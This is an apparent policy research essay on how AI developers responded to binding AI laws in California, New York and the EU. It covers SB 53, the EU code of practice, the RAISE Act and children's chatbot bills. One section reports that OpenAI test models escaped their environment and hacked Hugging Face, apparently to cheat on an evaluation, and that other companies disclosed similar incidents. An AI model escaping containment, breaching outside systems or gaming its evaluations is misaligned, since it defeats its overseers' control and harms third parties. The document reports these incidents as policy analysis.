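SB 53 matches what Anthropic had requested a year earlier, in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047. It leaves the content of safety plans to developers, creates no new regulator, omits SB 1047's rules for cloud providers, has narrower whistleblower protections and allows 15 days for incident reports. It also leaves out the shared liability that Anthropic had offered for developers whose defective plans contributed to a catastrophe, so Anthropic endorsed a law that demanded less of it than it had said it would accept.

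Anthropic's cut-off stayed the same from one bill to the next, which is evidence for the graded form of the voluntary-versus-binding explanation. The company also supported a bill once legislators had met its objections to SB 1047, which suggests that those objections were sincere.

Anthropic wanted the bill to go further in some respects. It asked that developers be required to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators be able to update the rules, even though legislators had just removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope. It also warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models. These positions are evidence against the idea that Anthropic wanted the weakest law available. But it did not ask legislators to restore the audits or the larger penalties.

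Anthropic registered its support for SB 53, a statute with fines. That contradicts the strict form of the explanation, in which developers resist any legal duty, at least as a claim about every developer. Defenders of the explanation can still reply that supporting a law that changes almost nothing is a minor exception.

### Did the law cost Anthropic anything?

One possible explanation is that developers accept rules that write into law what they already do. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's statement that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The explanation also fits the legislature's finding that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, although not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

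Anthropic cited its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the system cards it publishes with new models as examples of existing practice. These correspond to the law's first two duties. Anthropic gave no example of a company already reporting incidents or sending regular summaries of internal risks to a state agency, so SB 53 probably added some work, though not much for a company that was already making the assessments.

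The penalties were a more important addition, at least in principle. A company that breaks its framework now faces a fine for the breach itself, whereas before SB 53 it faced criticism and perhaps a deception case. But the fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue above which a company counts as a large frontier developer. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model at the bill's cost threshold could have brought a fine of up to $10 million.

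SB 53 also barred companies from abandoning a framework quietly. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to explain any changes in public, but nobody could enforce that promise. Under SB 53, a company has 30 days to publish a material change and justify it. But a company can still delete a commitment it finds inconvenient, explain why and remain in compliance. The penalty for breaking a framework may even encourage companies to write vague ones. Amodei had conceded much the same about transparency rules in 2024.

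How much the fines constrain developers will depend on enforcement. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released a coding model, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In a further allegation reported in September, the Midas Project, an advocacy group that had registered in support of SB 53, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). These are advocates' claims, not court findings, but they show that a promise in a company's own framework can now become the basis for a legal complaint.

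Even if the direct cost was low, Anthropic gave a reason for wanting a legal duty. It wrote that without the law, competition could give companies "growing incentives" to cut back their safety and disclosure work as their models became more powerful. With the law, there would be "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". A company that publishes its risk assessments gives information to its rivals and material to its critics, and its voluntary pledge does not oblige rivals to do the same. This argument serves Anthropic's interests as well as safety, but Anthropic still valued the law's binding force, which developers reject according to the strict explanation.

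One weakness of the existing-practice explanation is that Wiener had said SB 1047, too, asked large developers to do what they had already committed to doing, yet most of them opposed it. But SB 1047 would also have let the state argue in court that a company's precautions fell short of reasonable care, while SB 53 leaves the content of the precautions to the company. Developers may accept a law based on their existing practice only when they keep control of that practice.

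The second weakness is that existing practice does not explain why only Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Anthropic noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted approaches similar to its own, so the bill would have formalised their practices too, yet none of them registered support. Existing practice may still explain why SB 53 met less resistance than SB 1047.

### How other developers responded

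Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out the company's position in a letter to Newsom on 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). The letter did not name SB 53. Lehane asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's code of practice, or entered into a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had announced the previous week that it would sign the European code, and it had already committed to testing models with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it would have qualified almost at once.

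Lehane argued that federal bodies could conduct reviews that a state could not, including tests that need sensitive information. He also warned that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey US state laws and would benefit if their American competitors faced inconsistent rules. The next day, in a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) presented the choice as one between national standards and a patchwork of state rules.

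The proposal went beyond the reasonable aim of avoiding duplication. Lehane wrote that the European code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. If so, complying with both would have taken OpenAI little extra work, and his proposal would mainly have limited California's ability to enforce its own law. As worded, it also required a company only to have signed an agreement, not to be keeping it. A company could have met a legal duty in California by signing a voluntary agreement with a federal agency. Of all the developers' known requests on SB 53, this is the clearest evidence for the voluntary-versus-binding explanation.

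Fortune (2025) reported that Nathan Calvin, whose three-person non-profit worked on the bill, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken the bill's requirements. The letter supports that charge, although OpenAI could say it was only asking California to recognize equivalent rules. The enacted law allows such recognition much more narrowly. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's incident-reporting rules, but only if its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. A company that then breaks those requirements violates SB 53. The law offers no such option for the European code, or for the duty to publish a framework.

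Press accounts of OpenAI's position conflict. GovTech counted Meta and OpenAI among the bill's "largest and most vocal opponents". *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported, citing Politico, that neither company had publicly opposed it. Neither appears on the committee's list, which supports the second account as far as registered positions go, though the staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update theirs. OpenAI was therefore neutral on the formal record, but it had sought a way around the law.

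Google and Microsoft also appear on neither list. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta spokesperson Christopher Sgro said the company "supports balanced AI regulation" and called the law "a positive step in that direction" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". A company gives up very little by praising a law that has already been signed, so neither statement is much evidence of support. The title of KQED's article, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, gives a less flattering explanation for the warm reception.

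Tech Policy Press described industry reactions to SB 53 as more mixed than those to SB 1047, and the trade associations' filings show the same shift. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association jointly took an "oppose unless amended" position. Anthropic, a member of TechNet, again disagreed with the association.

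In their joint letter, which the committee reprinted, the associations acknowledged that the bill had improved. They wanted a 60-day period in which companies could correct violations, more time to investigate incidents, and clearer limits on a developer's responsibility for models that others had modified. They also complained that a company could face a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They wanted the law extended to cover dangerous models whatever the developer's revenue, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model. OpenAI, by contrast, had asked for an exemption for smaller developers.

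In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had offered to support a later measure that built on voluntary commitments. SB 53 came close to that description and they still did not support it, which casts doubt on the offer. But none of the objections the committee reprinted was to publishing a safety framework as such. Both bills covered the same type of harm, yet the groups rejected SB 1047 entirely and bargained over SB 53, which favours the graded explanation over the harm-type one.

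### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the models were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon after.

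None of this triggered SB 53's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that legislators had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats evolved. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Ziosi (2026) concluded that California would need to ensure the government received enough information about serious incidents.

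On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also called for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. In September, Lehane added that companies should have to give prompt written notice to anyone whose protected systems their models had broken into during development.

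OpenAI's request went further than supporting SB 53 as it stood, because the existing law lets each company choose its safeguards and OpenAI was asking the state to prescribe one. Judging by its 2024 and 2025 letters, that was well beyond the point at which it had previously objected. The graded explanation fits the request only if the cut-off can move, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI's moved. The hack is the obvious candidate, since it embarrassed the company and demonstrated a danger that the law did not cover.

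The existing-practice explanation fits better. By September, OpenAI had begun monitoring everything its Astra model did during a task, including its written reasoning, so it was asking the state to require something it already did. OpenAI said its new safeguards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research", which gave it a reason to want competitors to bear the same expense. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expanded rules could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers. Under SB 53's current thresholds, the effect would be limited for start-ups and greater for OpenAI's large rivals, because the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, and a company can want a rule for both reasons.

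The timing makes the request somewhat weaker evidence. California's legislative session was in its final days, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI could get the changes through. A company risks less by asking for a rule that may not pass than by supporting one that is about to. But OpenAI had publicly named a specific duty, which makes it harder for the company to later oppose a bill that contains it.

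SB 53 has so far played a smaller part in the aftermath of the hack than older laws. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the hack in November, and the caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. Such general laws can expose a developer to more liability than the statute legislators wrote for frontier models, which is another reason not to overestimate what Anthropic accepted by supporting SB 53 in 2025.

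Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun to describe its own record differently. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote on 9 September that OpenAI "has supported California's SB 53". That is accurate only for the period after Newsom signed it. In 2025 the company neither registered support nor endorsed the bill before passage, and it asked the governor for an alternative way to comply. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that it had lobbied against the legislation. Engadget wrongly stated that OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024; Wiener introduced that bill in 2025, and the company had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Calvin welcomed OpenAI's request for stronger rules but called its line about having supported SB 53 "a little funny". In his post, Lehane acknowledged that the recent jump in AI capabilities had changed OpenAI's mind about some of the four other California bills it was now endorsing,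 but he did not acknowledge any change of position on SB 53.

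## How did developers respond to binding rules in the European Union and New York?

OpenAI's first public call for binding rules went further than either California bill. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate hearing that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", which would give the agency blocking authority. Five weeks later, Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had been trying to narrow the European Union's AI Act, then the most comprehensive AI law in the world. Perrigo based the report on documents that TIME magazine had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

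### What OpenAI asked for in Europe

The draft Act put strict duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page white paper with four main requests:

- General-purpose systems, such as GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E 2, should not count as high risk by default. OpenAI accepted that customers could put GPT-3 to high-risk uses but argued that the model was not high-risk by itself.
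- Legislators should drop an amendment that would have classed a generative system as high risk if people could mistake its output for authentic human work. OpenAI thought the Act's labelling rules were enough.
- Providers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a potentially long official assessment.
- Some uses in employment and education should be exempt, such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person would then check.

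OpenAI got much of this. The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It created a separate category for "foundation models" with fewer duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training data. A spokesperson told Perrigo that OpenAI had supported the new category. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the strictest duties on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses rather than on those that build general-purpose models, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI influenced the result.

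OpenAI wrote the white paper eight months before Altman's testimony, and much of it concerned hiring, education and deceptive content, which are mostly present harms. Altman proposed licences for the most powerful systems. A company could have taken both positions if it accepted binding rules on catastrophic risk but resisted them on present harms, so the record up to mid-2023 fits quite well with the explanation that developers divide over the type of harm.

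The type-of-harm explanation fits less well with OpenAI's opposition in 2024 to SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risk and was much milder than a licensing system. Altman's testimony was also a general statement, made when no licensing bill was close to passing. The white paper contains some evidence for the voluntary-versus-binding explanation, because OpenAI described its own safeguards at length and appeared to suggest that they should keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now read this as "trust us to self-regulate". He told Perrigo that the company boasted about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum.

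Like OpenAI, some other large developers opposed parts of the EU AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, Google DeepMind opposed high-risk status for general-purpose models, and Meta lobbied in 2022 and 2023 against strict duties for these models and for exemptions for open-source systems. The institute recorded no position on the Act for Anthropic or xAI.

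### A binding law with a voluntary code

The final AI Act places duties directly on the companies that provide general-purpose models. Article 53 sets transparency and copyright duties for all of them. Article 55 also requires the small number of companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and are mandatory for companies that offer their models in Europe.

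A company that signs the code of practice can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the code. One that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53, and the third, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

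The arrangement covers both kinds of harm, so it is not a clean test of whether developers divide over the type of harm. Its copyright duties concern an existing dispute, and its systemic-risk duties extend beyond catastrophes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier-AI frameworks by CSIS, a Washington research institute, found that the EU's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the American state bills leave out.

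OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. They were among the first 26 signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) and the Commission's list. Google signed but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the company acknowledged that part of the Act and the code promoted safety, but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". It still has to satisfy the Act on transparency and copyright, by some other route.

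Meta refused to sign any part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for model developers and included measures that went far beyond the scope of the AI Act.

### Does signing count as accepting a binding rule?

Signing the EU's code of practice mostly doesn't show that a company supported the AI Act. By July 2025 the Act was already law, so companies were choosing between two ways of complying with it. The Commission told them that the code would mean less administrative work and more legal certainty than other methods. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US government had accused the Commission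 of forcing American companies to sign. A company that strongly disliked the Act could still have signed for these reasons.

For OpenAI, the signature also had a use outside Europe, since Lehane relied on it in his August 2025 letter to Newsom.

The signatures do not support the voluntary-versus-binding explanation either. The code is voluntary, but it gets most of its force from the law behind it, and nobody knows how many companies would have signed without that law. Developers' requests while legislators were still writing the Act are better evidence of their attitude to binding rules. The large developers whose lobbying is on record mostly asked for fewer duties.

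The two companies that held back are more informative than those that signed. xAI could sign each chapter separately, and it accepted only the one closest to catastrophic risk. This is what we would expect if developers divide over the type of harm, and it is one of the few cases in which a single company responded to both types of harm in the same document. But signing the safety chapter committed xAI to little extra, since Article 55 would have bound it anyway, and its complaint about copyright may have been about cost.

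Meta refused to sign the voluntary code, including its safety chapter, which neither explanation predicts. Kaplan objected that the code demanded more than the Act, so Meta may have seen it as adding to its legal duties under a voluntary label. If so, the refusal is consistent with a dislike of being bound. The refusal also shows that the advantages of signing were not overwhelming, so the other companies' signatures mean slightly more than they would if everyone had signed.

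### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the Act's general-purpose duties in their first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the European market, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The Act now lets a regulator both enforce the rules before harm occurs and block models, which neither SB 53 nor New York's law does. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

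The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests went to dozens of companies and covered security, safety and copyright, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

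The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents that summer in which their models had broken into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, added that the office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Both companies had signed the whole code but still faced scrutiny after serious incidents.

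It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from a test environment. California had found that SB 53's reporting rules did not apply to such an escape.

In November the Commission asked the two companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described an open letter from civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urging the EU to be ready to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check companies'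 claims, because the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. When the newsletter was published, the Commission was still gathering information. Developers' conduct under the Act will be better evidence of their attitude once one of them faces a Commission order that is burdensome to follow.

### New York's RAISE Act

In New York, companies could still influence the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after the legislature passed it in June 2025, because Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. The version the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human intervention.

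The bill required large developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek penalties for any violation, without showing that it had injured anyone or created an imminent threat. The final text of SB 1047 was less strict on that point. An early draft of the bill also required third-party evaluations. CSIS reports that this requirement met fierce opposition. It was removed before the legislature voted.

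On 9 December Hochul sent back a version with the original text crossed out. The replacement text matched SB 53 almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the act on 19 December on condition that legislators amend it the following year. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments became law on 27 March 2026. The table compares the text that passed and its replacement in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

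| Provision | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Whatever the developer's own published framework contains |
| Release | Ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk | No ban |
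| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including incidents that only show an increased risk | Within 72 hours, but mostly for incidents that cause harm |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Yes | No provision |
| Regulator | Attorney general | Attorney general, plus a new office that can make rules |

The change to incident reporting is important even though the deadlines are identical. The June text counted a model acting on its own initiative as a safety incident if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI models might well have met that test, but it did not meet SB 53's narrower definition, which the amended act copies.

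City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that legislators restored the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul's draft had replaced with California's 15 days, and required developers to describe in detail how they "handle" risks, not just how they approach them. The new office, within the Department of Financial Services, is stronger than anything in SB 53. It can add reporting requirements, and large developers must file a disclosure statement with it and pay towards its costs before operating a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company and its owners, so filing it is a form of registration rather than a licence that depends on safety.

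### Where the companies stood before and after the changes

Before the changes, most of the opposition came from trade associations. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta opposed the bill through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. A group with ties to Google also opposed it, arguing that it was too broad and could conflict with federal policy. Neither company appears to have filed its own letter, so this is weaker evidence of their positions than Google's registered opposition to SB 1047. Meanwhile, a political group supported by AI investors and executives was running advertisements against Alex Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors.

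The institute found no position on the bill for OpenAI or Anthropic, but Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, complained publicly in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and could endanger smaller companies. The second complaint is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Clark's criticism was not a formal company position, but it makes Anthropic's lack of one hard to interpret as approval.

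Axios reported that by December, AI companies and start-ups, which it did not name, were urging New York to make the bill more like SB 53. Their request concerned the content of the rules, and Hochul's draft granted it almost completely.

After Hochul signed the New York bill, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Tech:NYC (2025), which had opposed the original bill, called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". The main evidence of Google's and Meta's positions is again an association's statement.

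On the public record, support for the bill came only once it resembled SB 53. The type of harm had not changed between June and December, so it cannot account for the shift. The graded voluntary-versus-binding explanation can, because the deal removed the release ban and the state's power to judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough. Anthropic had objected to similar provisions in SB 1047. But the support is weak evidence because, like Meta's and OpenAI's praise for SB 53, it came only after the governor had signed.

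Tech:NYC gave a different explanation for the timing, which is that companies may have wanted the same rules in both states, whatever the rules were. That would explain a preference for identical definitions and reporting forms, but not the loss of the release ban, because a developer could have obeyed both that ban and SB 53. California could also have made the rules uniform by adopting New York's stricter terms, but there is no sign that any developer asked for that. Bores told City & State that some in the industry had tried to present SB 53 as a "ceiling on AI safety".

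The final law still exceeded that ceiling in places, but the two companies supported it. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California to drop a proposed new regulator and to allow 15 days for incident reports. Seventeen months later it welcomed this law, which included a new regulator and a 72-hour deadline. Neither feature lets the state decide whether a model is safe enough to release, which suggests that Anthropic objected most to the state having that power, not to regulators or short deadlines as such.

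## Do developers ever support binding rules on present harms?

A developer's support for a binding rule on present harms counts against both explanations. In August 2024, Jason Kwon wrote OpenAI's letter against SB 1047. That month he also wrote to the author of another California bill, AB 3211, to support it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules*. AB 3211 would have required technology companies to label AI-generated content, which Kwon said would help people understand where online material came from. OpenAI was therefore opposing a binding rule on catastrophic risk while supporting one on a present harm, the reverse of what the harm-type explanation predicts.

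Supporting AB 3211 was probably a small concession for OpenAI, which had already made a similar promise in the White House commitments of 2023. The trade association BSA had earlier called the bill "unworkable", partly because of tight deadlines for reporting watermark failures. Legislators dropped the reporting duty, and OpenAI then backed the bill, as Microsoft and Adobe reportedly did. The bill did not become law. Anthropic followed much the same course with SB 53.

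### Deepfakes and discrimination

Some developers also supported two federal measures on deepfakes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. Meta and Google supported the act. The NO FAKES Act, which senators introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would let people sue over unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness. OpenAI supported the 2024 version, and Google's YouTube supported the 2025 one.

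These are binding rules on present harms, but most of the duties fall on people who make or share the material and on platforms that host it. The 48-hour deadline binds Meta and Google as platform owners, not as companies that train models. Trade associations that opposed SB 1047 had argued that the law should target the person who misuses a model, and a developer could support both federal measures and still hold that principle.

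Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems, such as hiring and lending tools, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. Technology trade associations pressed for changes, and in August 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. The associations' lobbying is weak evidence of frontier developers' views, because they also represented many companies that only use AI.

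### The campaign against AB 1064

Bills on children's chatbots are a better test, since they regulate products that frontier developers sell. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covered companion chatbots, defined as systems that simulate a sustained humanlike relationship with a user. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1064* (2025), barred companies from offering one to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of conduct. These included encouraging self-harm or violence, engaging in sexually explicit exchanges, offering therapy without professional supervision, and prioritizing validation of the user's beliefs over accuracy or safety. The Attorney General could seek $25,000 per violation, and families could sue for actual and punitive damages.

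On 5 September 2025, legislators narrowed the bill by removing whistleblower protections, a restriction on training models with children's personal information, and rules for several other uses of AI. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an analysis written after the bill failed, says some of these provisions had "raised opposition concerns". Three days after the changes, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) still listed six associations against the bill, including TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce. It listed no AI developer on either side.

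CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025), which four other associations co-signed, set out the industry's case against the bill. The associations argued that the bill's definition might cover nearly every chatbot, since most retain some context and will discuss personal matters if asked. They also argued that 16- and 17-year-olds have a constitutional right to receive information, that companies would resort to intrusive age checks, and that private lawsuits would encourage lawyers to stretch vague wording.

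The point about definitions had some merit, because a general-purpose assistant that asks how a student is feeling might have counted as a companion chatbot. The economic argument was much weaker. CCIA warned that California could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax receipts by the end of the decade. It assumed that the state would miss the main economic gains from AI because most practical uses would be "effectively banned" or restricted to a tiny share of users. A bill about children's companion chatbots was very unlikely to have that effect.

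The campaign against AB 1064 also included advertisements, which TechNet ran in September. NetChoice's *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* (2025) listed the bill among five that the group wanted Newsom to reject. Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. In his veto message, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, he wrote that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He signed SB 243, Padilla's milder chatbot law, the same day. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign".

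This opposition fits both explanations. It is also mostly evidence about trade associations, since it is unclear how strongly any individual frontier developer in TechNet wanted the bill to fail.

### The ballot measure

OpenAI's next move is harder for either explanation to account for. On 9 January 2026, it and Common Sense Media announced that they would merge their competing proposals for a California ballot measure, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026). OpenAI's was the initiative that Padilla had criticised. The combined text, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), contained a good deal of new law:

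- Companies would have to estimate users' ages and apply protective settings when they could not tell.
- They would have to assess risks to children every year, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and follow a protocol for users who expressed suicidal thoughts.
- They could not show children targeted advertising, or sell their data without parental consent.
- An independent auditor would check compliance every year and the company would send the report to the Attorney General, who would enforce the rules and impose penalties.

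The measure's definitions were also narrow. It limited "severe harm" to significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, which excluded purely psychological damage. It restricted simulated romance only if the exchange was sexually explicit or materially interfered with the child's real relationships. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), the advocacy group Children Now complained of "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement. In March, a coalition of advocates published an open letter urging Californians to oppose "OpenAI writing its own regulations". OpenAI and Common Sense Media paused the campaign, but their ballot committee remained open, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of a parallel bill.

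OpenAI asked voters to impose audits and state penalties on the company, so the measure contradicts the strict view that developers oppose all binding rules. But OpenAI helped write the terms, so its response to a bill written by legislators is a stronger test.

### How SB 1119 differed from AB 1064

Padilla introduced that bill, SB 1119, on 17 February 2026, and Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks joined him as authors. It built on the ballot measure but went further. In a letter sent to Newsom on 28 August, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote that the company "strongly supports" the bill. Newsom signed it on 10 September. The three legislators called it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts.

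The table compares AB 1064 with the enacted text of SB 1119, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces. Most of the new duties begin in July 2027.

| Provision | AB 1064 (vetoed 2025) | SB 1119 (enacted 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | No companion chatbot for children unless it is "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of conduct | "Reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of conduct, including simulated romantic interest |
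| Default settings for children | None | No push notifications; limits on memory; one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes them |
| Age assurance | From 2027, treat users as children unless the company has reasonably determined otherwise | Determine each user's age, or apply the protections to everyone |
| Audits | None | Independent audits every two years, starting by 2029 for existing products; companies with revenue below $500 million exempt until 2032 |
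| Private right to sue | For actual harm from any violation; actual and punitive damages | For actual harm from breaches of certain safeguards; actual damages but no express punitive damages |
| State enforcement | Attorney General; $25,000 per violation; injunctions | Public prosecutors; up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence and $15,000 for intentional violations; injunctions for the Attorney General |

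Age assurance cannot explain why OpenAI supported SB 1119, because the new law is at least as strict. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) notes that many other states protect minors only once a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. California will require companies to rely on an age signal from the user's device, or to use another method if there is no signal. The Attorney General's proposed regulations for cases without a signal would not accept a user's own statement of age. In 2025, the associations had warned about intrusive age checks, but OpenAI listed determining users' ages first among the provisions it supported.

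The bills' scope does not explain it either. With some exceptions, SB 1119 covers any chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship. Eichen and Leong expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots. AB 1064's definition was narrower because it covered only systems that also asked unprompted questions about emotions.

The support is more surprising because OpenAI named independent audits in its letter as one of the provisions it backed. Legislators had removed audits from SB 53 to meet industry objections. TechNet told the Assembly committee in 2026 that legislators had also removed them from SB 243 after industry engagement, and it objected to bringing them back as costly and intrusive.

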